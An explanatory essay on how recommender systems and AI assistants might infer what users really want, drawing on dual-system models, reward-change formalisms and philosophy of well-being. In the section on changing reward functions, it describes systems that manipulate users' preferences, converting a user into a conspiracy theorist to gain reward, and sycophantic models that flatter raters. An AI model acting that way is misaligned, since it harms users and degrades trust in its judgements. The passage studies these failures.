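A platform can estimate p by asking users how many items they wanted to consume. In the model, people want 1/(1 − q) items and consume p/(1 − p) more items than that, so if people who consume nine items say they wanted five, the extra four imply that p is 0.8. The platform needs only enough answers to learn whether a type of content resembles crisps or salad. It should not then minimise the time users regret, because people who never visit regret nothing, and moreish content may be worth having if it is also good.

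A platform can also suggest a break, which gives users a chance to decide with system 2 whether to stay. Those who were merely hooked will leave, so many departures at the break suggest that the content is moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these conclusions depend on designers already understanding how breaks and autoplay affect people, which they cannot learn from the data alone.

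Return visits are another possible signal, since people may think harder about whether to come back next week than about whether to watch one more video. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who work at Meta, propose to infer benefit from them. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Here the events are visits:

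rate of visits = μ + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and s is the time since a given past visit. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of further visits which that past visit triggers through system 1 and system 2, and they depend on what the user saw. The numbers b₁ and b₂ set how fast each effect fades. The key assumption is that b₁ is larger than b₂, so the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of benefit. If b₁ is 2 per day and b₂ is 0.1 per day, then 86 per cent of the visits triggered by impulse come within a day, compared with about 10 per cent of those triggered by benefit. A video that brings people back the same evening but has no effect on the following week would count as moreish.

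Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data on visits would separate the two effects. In simulations, recommendations based on inferred benefit served users much better than recommendations based on engagement, but the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. The model also excludes long-term addiction, so it would count a lasting compulsion, such as opening an app every night for years, as a lasting benefit.

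Ratings may help too. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment is the actual benefit the user gets from the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment weighs more in ratings, because rating takes more reflection than choosing.

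For example, suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in choices and 0.8 in ratings, and temptation has the remaining 0.7 and 0.2. A documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a game show has 3 and 8. The documentary scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 as a choice and 6.8 as a rating. The game show scores 6.5 as a choice and 4 as a rating. The user therefore watches the game show but rates the documentary higher. An observer who knew the weights could calculate each programme's enrichment and temptation from its two scores. If choices and ratings had the same weights, the two scores would be identical, so the second would add no information.

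The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise do, as well as on how enriching each programme is. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, but finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. In the example, suppose the user's alternative is scrolling through a news feed, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6. Scrolling scores 4.5 as a choice, so a user who was offered the documentary would go on scrolling. A user who was offered the game show would watch it and get an enrichment of 3 instead of 1. If the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, it scores only 3.4. The user would then choose either programme over studying, even though studying is better for them, so the best recommendation is none at all. To help the user, a system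 therefore needs to know about the part of their life that it does not observe.

Anwar and colleagues report that their method beat recommenders that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The ratings record people's opinions of films, so the MovieLens test supports the method only as far as those opinions reflect how much the films enriched them.

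A platform can learn more by varying what it offers. Suppose five of 100 users love jazz. Every user finds any given pop song appealing half the time, and gains 1 from playing it. The jazz lovers also find any given jazz track appealing half the time, but gain 20 from playing it. The others never play jazz. If each user visits once and the platform offers two pop songs per visit, it gets 75 plays and the users gain 75 in total. If it swaps one pop song for a jazz track, plays fall to about 51, but the total gain rises to about 99, because jazz lovers pick the jazz whenever it appeals to them. Once the platform has identified the jazz lovers, it can keep offering them one song of each kind and go back to offering everyone else two pop songs, which brings plays back to 75 and raises the total gain to about 122.

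A platform that counted only plays would have no reason to run this trial, which loses plays at first and never gains any extra. The trial also works only because the platform knows in advance that people who choose jazz get a lot out of it. From choices alone, the platform could not distinguish an enthusiast from someone who took every video on offer because each one left them wanting more.

### Why system 2 should count as the person

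All these methods separate two influences on behaviour and label one of them as benefit, but the label can be wrong even when the separation is right. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* gives several interpretations of the formula it uses to recover a person's deliberate ranking. In the original one, the person deliberates with some fixed probability and picks the best option, and otherwise chooses intuitively. The same formula describes a shopper who follows a magazine's recommended ranking with that probability and otherwise chooses intuitively. An analyst could recover the ranking from the shopper's choices, but could not tell from those choices whether it reflected the shopper's own judgement or the magazine's.

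Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the example of a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 can overrule system 1, but the effort reduces the value of the choice by some multiple of what system 1 would lose. If the multiple is 3, the kale is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to the dieter at the moment of choice and the doughnut is worth −1, so the dieter eats the doughnut.

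The result changes if the dieter orders a day ahead. If system 2 values tomorrow's rewards at 99 per cent of today's and system 1 at 60 per cent, kale is worth 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81 and the doughnut −0.99, so the dieter orders kale. When Peysakhovich simulated such dieters walking around a grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked doughnuts. A method with the right two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked them. A method whose model was slightly wrong about whether system 1 anticipates being overruled sometimes made the same mistake as the standard one.

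Peysakhovich notes that one can use a two-system model to judge whether an intervention makes someone better off, but only if system 2's reward function is the person's true one. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise acknowledge that one could describe their user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and they treat the long-run self's preferences as the "actual" ones.

One good reason to favour system 2 in cases like these is that it takes account of consequences that system 1 leaves out. Another is that people favour it themselves when they pay a trainer to get them out of bed at six or add break reminders to their feeds. Someone who pays to remove an option from their future self evidently does not think the later choice would express what they want.

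But careful plans can be worse for a person than impulses. Someone with anorexia may resolve to skip dinner, then eat because they are hungry. A two-system model would classify the meal as a lapse, and an assistant built on that model would help the person resist eating. The same problem arises when someone who overworks plans to spend every weekend at the office but goes to the beach on impulse. The model's equations don't depend on which reward function is wiser, so they would work just as well if the labels on the two functions were swapped.

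In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued more generally that psychology offers no support for the model of a person used in much of behavioural economics. In their view, that model treats a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become actions. The economist's task is then to remove the distortions and work out what the inner agent wants.

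A cafeteria customer might take cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. The usual explanation is that the customer truly prefers one of them and the display interferes with that preference. But if the customer had complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, these would help them get what they want and would not determine which one they should want. Seeing the cake at the front might still make it more appealing, without any error of reasoning. In that case, the customer has no preference independent of the display for an observer to discover.

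This objection is weak in the case of the man with the cherry allergy, who is mistaken about a plain fact that he would want to know. It is much stronger when someone knows everything relevant but feels differently at different times. The owner of the smart pantry is an intermediate case, because they disown their night-time choices, but only when they are not making them.

### Ranking only what choices agree on

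Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, also economists, proposed an alternative in 2009 that does not rely on a true self. They distinguish a person's options from the setting in which the person chooses, such as the time of day, the order of the list or the default. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second, in any setting, when the first is also available. If the person's choices between two options conflict across settings, the criterion leaves them unranked.

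Suppose the owner of the pantry orders small bags of crisps on Sunday mornings and takes large bags from the cupboard at night. In both settings, they never choose vinegar crisps when anything else is available. On Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, small and large bags both rank above the vinegar crisps, but neither ranks above the other. An assistant could safely stop buying vinegar crisps, but the criterion would not help it choose a bag size.

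The criterion assumes much less than the two-system models, and an assistant that followed it would rarely override people on the basis of a contested theory of their minds. But it is awkward for systems with long memories, because it is likely to rank fewer pairs of options as the record grows longer and more varied. A new setting can break an agreement among a person's choices but can never restore one that has already broken.

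Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard some choices, for instance where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This would resolve the cherry pie example. An analyst who also discarded all the night-time choices as impulsive would get a ranking of bag sizes, but only by privileging system 2 again. The criterion also counts a mistake as a preference if the person makes it in every situation. If someone chooses whisky over tea at home, in bars and on holiday, whisky ranks above tea, even if drinking it makes them miserable every morning.

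### A system that alters the wants it serves

The models so far assume that the user's wants stay fixed, though Kleinberg and colleagues name habit formation as a subject for future work. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order a burger. It is unclear which of the two instructions the assistant should follow.

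The case gets harder if the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. Suppose its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling content about it, even though the outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

Carroll and colleagues describe such situations with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The standard model has states, actions and a single reward function. Theirs adds cognitive states, which cover whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person between cognitive states. Each reward function can assign a value to any action, including actions taken while the person is in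 a different cognitive state. This matters because people have views about what should happen to them if they change. For example, someone can want their family to ignore them if they ever join a cult.

In the main example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist for as long as it kept showing them. Bob's two possible selves value the system's actions as follows:

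| Who judges | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the reward that Bob gives at each step, judged by the standards he has at that step. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 10 each time, for a total of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step, then 100 at each of the next two because the theories have changed his standards, for a total of 100. The system therefore converts him, although by his original standards those three steps are worth −300. Over two steps, conversion would earn 0 and leaving him alone 20, so a system that planned only two steps ahead would not convert him.

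Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that the user cannot reverse. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. This requires no intention to manipulate, because changing the user is just another way to collect reward. They point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work much like this, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

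Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it isn't a general solution. In another of their examples, clickbait gets more attention today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that considers only the next click chooses the clickbait. One that plans further ahead avoids it, but would leave Bob unprotected.

### Eight notions of alignment

If a person's wants change, a designer has to decide which of that person's selves should judge what the system does. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table below applies them to Bob and to Derek, whom they adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI system could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it once he had. Bob starts out as he is now, and Derek starts out ambitious.

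| Notion of alignment | Who judges | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they then are | It converts him | It leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | It converts him | It pushes him into poetry and stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | It leaves him alone | It pushes him into poetry |
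| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It leaves him alone | It pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how their wants develop | It leaves him alone | It leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | It leaves him alone | It pushes him into poetry |
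| Privileged reward | One self, whom the designer selects | It depends on the self | It depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | It leaves him alone | It leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to change people, because it counts only their judgement at the end. It is attractive because people often judge best in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues say it resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which a person judges a response after reading it. A model can score well by improving the response or by influencing the reader's judgement, for example with flattery or a confident tone. They suggest this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

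Initial reward seems safer because the system cannot gain by changing the user's preferences, but it prevents people from growing. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. A therapy chatbot that learned what a patient wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would go on encouraging them. Derek's case shows that a system using initial reward can still change the person, because fulfilling someone's ambition can turn them into someone who hates the result.

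Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and they do so by being extremely cautious. The drawback is that they also leave Diana alone. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she had energy she would be glad of it and would want more. Many people would think that the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same numbers as Bob, so any rule based only on those numbers must treat them alike.

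This extends Armstrong and Mindermann's result, in which an observer could not find out what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues give the system all of a person's reward functions and the exact effects of every action, and it still can't tell from these which self to serve. They doubt that a person has a single "true reward function" over time, and they doubt even more that anyone could find it.

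The argument rests on tiny examples, with numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose to be plausible rather than by measuring anyone. The examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers acknowledge that their formalism also has no direct way for people to express preferences about changing their preferences. It therefore leaves out what many people would consider the main difference between the two cases. Diana may have hired the trainer because she wants to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob never asked anyone to change his view of the world. An assistant that knew this would have a reason to treat them differently. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without having a theory of how to do it.

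### What a long history records

An interaction history is harder to interpret when the system can change its user. Suppose someone has spent three years watching political videos that the system recommended. The system could have gradually learned what the user already liked or gradually created that taste, and the record could fit either explanation. If the record starts only after the change, it contains only the person's present tastes.

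The part of the problem that comes from showing some topics more often than others is easy to correct. Suppose a user clicks on 50 per cent of the items they see about politics and 50 per cent of those about gardening. If the system shows 90 political items and 10 about gardening, it will record about 45 political clicks and 5 gardening clicks. Dividing by the number of items shown recovers the equal interest. But if months of seeing mostly politics have raised the user's click rate for it to 60 per cent, the same division gives 60 per cent for politics and 50 per cent for gardening. This accurately measures what the user now prefers, but the system partly caused that preference. If it responds by showing still more politics, it may strengthen the effect, and its predictions will look increasingly accurate.

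Systems other than recommenders can also influence users in this way. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence from psychology and economics that people partly build their preferences while making choices and answering questions. After a difficult choice, people often value the option they took more than they did before, especially if their initial preference was weak. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the two figures carry the same information. An assistant that asks a user whether they would prefer a quiet holiday or an adventurous one may thus help create the preference that it then stores in its long-term memory. In later conversations, it would treat that preference as a fact about the user.

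Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to general values. If they are right, a system could change many of a person's daily wants without changing their values, and a record of daily choices would mostly capture the layer that is easiest to influence.

To measure its influence on a user, a system would need to compare how the user developed with how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence by this comparison, but admit that it is often hard to say what "without it" means in practice. A company could withhold personalised recommendations from a random group of users and compare their tastes with everyone else's after a year. That would show the average effect across many users, but not which of a particular user's interests came from the system, because nobody can observe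 the same person both with and without it.

Even a perfect measurement of how an assistant changes what users want would not settle which changes are acceptable, since teachers and friends also change what people want, often for the better. A developer might ask people what they hope for before they start using an assistant, and keep the answers as a standard that the assistant could not have shaped. The answers would be useful evidence if a user's wants later moved in a direction they had hoped to avoid. But treating the answers as final would turn them into an initial reward, and would hold users to views they held before the experiences that changed their minds.

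## Philosophical arguments about judging a life from outside

Anyone who decides which of a user's changing wants an assistant should serve is judging what is good for the user from outside, without living the user's life. Parents, doctors and friends make such judgements all the time, and philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust them. Many of the philosophers' arguments concern one of two faults in such judgements.

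An outside view of a life is partial when relevant parts of the life are missing, as restaurant meals were from the smart pantry's data. It is distorted when the observer sees part of the life but gets a false picture of it. This can happen because someone has selected what the observer sees, because the person is performing for the observer, or because the observer interprets everything by their own values. For example, a man who knows that his doctor will read his food diary may write down the salads and leave out the pies.

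More data can make a view more complete, but it often doesn't correct a distortion. Suppose that in four weeks a woman has 24 pleasant evenings with her husband and quarrels with him on the other four. She discusses two of the quarrels with her assistant because she wants advice, and mentions one pleasant evening. Quarrels make up a seventh of her evenings but two thirds of those in the record. If this pattern continues for ten years, the record will cover about 390 evenings, and quarrels will still make up two thirds of them. The assistant could correct the figure if it knew what share of each kind of evening she mentions, but it cannot learn that from what she mentions.

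### Mill and James on observers

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should not force adults to act for their own good. One of his reasons is that even the most ordinary person can know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Anyone who overrules them has to rely on "general presumptions", such as the belief that gamblers ruin themselves. These may be false, and even when they are true, Mill thinks people who know a case only from outside are as likely as not to misapply them.

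A long interaction history weakens this argument. Mill was thinking of legislators and the public, who know little about any individual. An assistant that has helped someone with their budget for six years may have good evidence that they bet ten pounds a month and never more, and that the presumption about gamblers therefore does not fit them.

Mill also writes that when the public condemns how someone lives, it often ignores that person's pleasure or convenience and considers only its own preferences. Some people, he adds, even feel injured by conduct that they merely find distasteful. Seeing more of the conduct would not make such observers fairer. Language models learn from text full of such judgements, so a model could repeat them about a user even if it had a detailed record of that user's life.

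Mill adds that other people usually have little at stake in how someone's life goes, unless they are strongly attached to that person. A company that runs an assistant has a stake in its users, but a largely commercial one, and collecting more data does not change that.

Mill's conclusion rules out force but allows advice. He wishes people would point out one another's faults more freely than politeness allows, and he accepts that they may press advice on someone who does not want it, as long as that person makes the final decision. He also thinks that the mistakes people make against advice do less harm than letting others constrain them, so better information alone would not give an observer the right to take over. He limits all this to adults of ordinary understanding. To the objection that some habits, such as drunkenness, have ruined people in every generation, so that experience has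 settled the matter, he replies that society has each person's whole childhood to teach them prudence, and that coercing adults tends to provoke defiance. These are good reasons not to coerce drinkers, but they do little to answer the objector's claim to know that drunkenness is bad for them.

Forty years later, William James went further and argued that spectators are bound to miss what matters in another person's life. In *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings* (1899), he describes travelling through the mountains of North Carolina, where settlers had cleared small valleys to plant corn. He saw charred stumps, dead trees and a rough log cabin, and thought that no modern person should be willing to live like that for a day. When he asked his driver what sort of people made these clearings, the driver replied, "All of us," and explained that people there were not happy unless they were bringing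 one of the valleys under cultivation. James realised that the stumps reminded the settlers of their own hard work, and that the cabin meant safety for their families.

James had looked at the clearings carefully, and another week of looking would probably have given him more detail without changing his opinion. One remark from his driver, who lived there, changed his mind. Recommender systems that rely on clicks are in much the same position as James before the driver spoke. An assistant's record of conversations can contain remarks like the driver's, and a long record may contain many.

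He borrows a harder case from an essay by Robert Louis Stevenson. As boys, Stevenson and his friends went out on dark September nights with smelly tin lanterns hidden under their buttoned coats. The lanterns lit nothing, and the boys' pleasure was in knowing they had them. An observer would have seen cold, wet boys. A transcript of their conversation, even one covering the whole season, would not have explained the pleasure, since Stevenson calls the talk silly and incidental to it. By Stevenson's account, the way to learn what the boys enjoyed was to ask them.

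James goes too far when he says that the truer view belongs to whichever side feels more. A gambler on a winning streak feels more than the friend who wants him to go home, but the friend may have the truer view. The driver's remark is also limited evidence, because he spoke for everyone in the valleys and James does not report asking the settlers' wives whether the clearings meant the same to them. Still, the story shows that an attentive observer can be confidently wrong and can find this out by asking. James thought the settlers would have been just as blind to the point of his academic life. In *Human Blindness*, a reply to James, Lachs distinguishes ten kinds of blindness where James described one, and concludes that only gradual improvement is possible or even desirable.

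### The fully informed adviser

Both a person and an observer can misjudge the person's life out of ignorance. The ideal-adviser account tries to avoid this by defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes Peter Railton's well-known 1986 formulation, in which a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and reasoned without error.

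The account appeals to some AI researchers because it seems to describe something a computer could estimate. A system could model how someone makes decisions, replace the false beliefs in the model with true ones, and calculate what the person would then choose. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed that advanced AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster.

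It is hard to say how much the adviser should correct. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) starts with easy cases. Cathy would love having a cat but wrongly believes she is allergic to them. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting one. A single fact would be enough for either of them. But some people would want to go to the opera only after hearing some, and others only after training their taste. Someone might be too shy to enjoy being a comedian or too impatient to enjoy being a parent, and might be able to change.

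To allow for all this, an adviser would have to consider every option from the point of view of every kind of person she could become. Somebody would then have to decide which of those people was the right one to ask. Noggle says he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or a business degree if he became more worldly. Nobody can call one of these personalities correct without already having a view about what is good for him.

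### Comparing very different lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. According to a post on the forum LessWrong by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, Sobel starts from the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. For instance, an adviser who had lived as a nun and then ran a nightclub would experience the nightclub as a former nun, not as its usual owner would.

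Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia after each life and restoring all her memories at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a life alongside many others may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive her mad. An adviser who had known perfection might also see the actual person's life much as people imagine life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

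Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, uses ice cream to explain her reasoning. Eating liquorice ice cream does not give anyone new tastes, so one person can try liquorice and peach and compare them. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of indifference is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser would be puzzling, but not that one is impossible.

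Sobel also points out that people change over time, so each person has many ideal advisers, who may disagree. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament in which different informed versions of a person vote and trade with one another. Voting alone may not settle much. Suppose that three informed versions of a woman rank the places where she could live:

| Age of the adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
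|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | City | Village | Coast |
| 45 | Village | Coast | City |
| 65 | Coast | City | Village |

Two of the three advisers prefer the city to the village, two prefer the village to the coast, and two prefer the coast to the city, so no place wins. The advisers could trade, with one giving way here in return for getting her way on another question. The result would then depend on how many votes each adviser started with and which ages were represented. Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge that the choice of members matters. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, random selection would produce a parliament of mostly insane members.

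They think such problems are more serious for a philosopher than for an engineer. Railton wanted to define a person's good, so his account fails if it gives a wrong or indefinite answer in any case. An engineer who only wants to estimate someone's good can tolerate some errors. But this reply raises a problem, which follows from a point the philosopher David Enoch made in 2005. People put fresh batteries in a watch because they want it to match the time, which does not depend on the watch. If an adviser's opinion is likewise only evidence about a person's good, then something else makes things good for that person, and the engineer needs some idea of what it is to know whether the adviser is reliable.

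A defender of ideal advisers can also drop the requirement that an adviser be able to rank all possible lives. Perhaps nobody can rank a life of scholarship against a life at sea, and an adviser who said so would be right.

Sobel's argument bears mainly on choices between very different lives. An interaction history covers only the life the user has led, so a longer history adds nothing about other lives. It does add the opinions of more of the user's past selves, which may conflict. Records of other people, such as thousands who moved from a city to a village, could help. But applying their experience to this user would rely on a general presumption, with the risk that Mill described. Most everyday advice, such as telling a man with a cherry allergy not to eat the pie, is easier because it does not require comparing complete lives.

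### Why anyone should listen to the adviser

Rosati also doubts that a perfect adviser would have authority over the actual person. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely tells her friends what is wrong with them. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser must be able to empathise with them, and so might want her to be gentler. But if the woman lacks empathy, that wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of them wants it. Noggle quotes a blunter version of this objection from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks a person could reasonably answer "So what?" on hearing what an ideal observer would want.

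Shemmer raises a related problem. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows nothing about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an adviser wanted leisure for herself and hard work for the person she advised, we would naturally conclude that she was cruel. Supporters of the account hope that the adviser will be benevolent. But being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and the account was supposed to explain what is good for someone.

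Several philosophers respond by bringing the adviser closer to the actual person. Rosati herself thinks an adviser can have authority if the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view. Norlin suggests an adviser who knows everything this particular person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Noggle would base a person's good on the central concerns that make them who they are. Dave has never wanted a cat, but if companionship is one of his central concerns, a cat would serve something he already cares about.

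Shemmer proposes that an adviser should recommend only what she could, at least in principle, justify to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust. If the adviser has converted to a religion, and the evidence permits but does not require this, she could not count conversion as part of the actual person's good just because she would like them to convert too. Shemmer considers this the only coherent reading of Railton's account, but argues that it conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by wellbeing.

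An assistant could come much closer to these modest advisers than to Railton's. It can learn from the record what the user cares about and give reasons in those terms, but it cannot live the user's possible lives. A longer record helps it identify the user's central concerns, because a concern that has lasted for years is more likely to be central than one that appeared last week. It helps less when the user is about to make a choice that will change those concerns.

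### Choices that change the person who makes them

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which focuses on experiences that people cannot properly imagine until they have had them and that also change what they value. Her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Suppose everyone who has become a vampire is delighted and says that no human could understand. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence for someone still human, since the change may have caused it. A system that learned from thousands of satisfied parents would face the same difficulty, because the parents judge their lives by values that parenthood may have given them, much as Bob, in the example from Carroll and colleagues, approved of conspiracy theories once he believed them.

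Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. Farbod Akhlaghi, a philosopher at Cambridge, concludes that people have a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", according to the university's account of his work. This is the right to discover for oneself who one will become through such choices. Akhlaghi thinks that well-meaning friends often violate this right. For example, a friend might try to stop someone from taking a lower-paid job because it would not pay for that person's expensive tastes, but the person might manage on the lower salary or lose those tastes.

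On this view, even a reasoned argument can be disrespectful if the friend argues as though they knew what the experience would be like for the other person. Supplying facts when asked can be acceptable. Weightier moral considerations, such as preventing a murder, can override the right. The more a choice affects someone's identity and values, the stronger the reasons for interfering must be, so interfering with a decision about going to university needs far more justification than interfering with one about eating a cheeseburger.

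Akhlaghi is right that the friend cannot know how things will turn out, but the friend can still foresee some consequences. If the new salary will not cover the rent, the person will have trouble paying it whatever their tastes become. A friend who said nothing about a serious risk would seem to deserve some blame. Still, no record can include the person who would result from the choice, because that person does not exist yet. The chooser lacks this information too, so the case for leaving the decision to them has to rest on the value of shaping one's own life rather than on their knowing better.

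### Preferences adapted to deprivation

The reasons to distrust a person's own view are stronger when they have had few opportunities. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to fit poor options. Jon Elster's book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

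Before the programme, a record of what these women said would have contained few complaints about water, and a longer record would only have made an observer more confident that they were content. Asking what the women would want if they had more information may not correct this mistake either. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a preference adapted to an oppressive environment is not better informed or more rational than the one it replaced, so a system that looks for informed preferences may have no basis for choosing between the two.

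An outsider who knows how people live elsewhere may notice what a deprived person has stopped hoping for. But Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders can also think people have lowered their hopes when they haven't. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may be as hungry as he is and think she deserves as much, but give way because she depends on his income. An outsider who tried to raise her self-esteem would be solving the wrong problem, because she lacks money of her own.

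Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She wants development workers to talk to the people concerned before concluding that a preference is adaptive. A long record of a user's behaviour could help by showing whether a preference changed when conditions improved. If a user goes years without asking about evening classes, then asks about them the week after a grant makes them affordable, the earlier silence probably did not reflect a lack of interest. The record is much less informative about someone whose circumstances never improve. Applying the definition also requires some idea of what basic flourishing involves, which an AI system cannot learn from the user's behaviour.

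Some cases remain difficult even with that idea. Suppose a man who has lost the use of his legs says his life is as good as before. He may have lowered his standards, or discovered that walking mattered less than he had assumed. A doctor who has never used a wheelchair may be too quick to choose the first explanation.

### Authority over one's own mind

Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, argues that it makes no sense to say that algorithms could know people better than they know themselves, as writers on technology often predict. An algorithm has data about what someone did, whereas the person experiences events as happening to them, connects those events with earlier experiences and keeps reinterpreting them. This activity helps to make the person who they are. Razinsky concludes that self-knowledge differs in kind from data about a person, so no amount of data could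 exceed it.

Razinsky's main example comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who realised at 21 that he was gay. Harari wonders whether an algorithm could have detected this when he was 14 by tracking whether his eyes followed men or women on a beach. Razinsky accepts that an algorithm might have classified him correctly. But he argues that how a person comes to understand themselves as gay, with whatever resistance or relief this involves, is part of what being gay is for them, and the algorithm would have had no information about it.

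Razinsky concedes that people know themselves badly and often do not notice what makes them act, as when they buy chocolate only because it is next to the till. He also concedes that an algorithm could detect a developing illness before the patient does. These concessions matter to the question of what is good for someone, because a warning about an illness is useful whether or not it counts as knowledge of the patient as a subject.

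Razinsky's argument is stronger when the meaning of an event matters. One person may stop phoning their mother out of anger and another because they now live with her, and the two call logs could look the same. However, Razinsky writes mainly about systems that collect clicks, eye movements and similar data. A user who tells an assistant why the calls stopped adds some of their own interpretation to the record, though only as much as they choose to share.

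Casey Doyle's *Listening to Algorithms* examines why it seems out of place to let an AI system investigate one's own mind. Doyle compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law, where people also feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict based on algorithmic evidence. Suppose nine in ten users whose messages resemble Anna's leave their partners within a year. If Anna wonders whether she will leave and treats this figure as the answer, she overlooks that the decision is hers. She would still have to make it even if more data raised the figure to 99 in 100.

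This kind of authority covers what people intend and commit themselves to, but it does not extend so easily to what is good for them. Anna's decision can settle whether she will try to save the relationship, but not whether saving it will make her happy. She needs evidence for that, and an observer may have some.

### How an outsider can correct self-deception

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Alberto Giubilini and colleagues propose training a language model on a person's writing and other data about them. The model would infer the person's values, including any that have shifted over time, and state them explicitly, though when they wrote the paper, Giubilini and colleagues were unsure whether language models could do this well. The user could then consider whether they live by these values and what kind of person they want to become. Other proposals for AI moral advisers rely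 either on values fixed in advance or on users' introspection, which is little help to people who deceive themselves.

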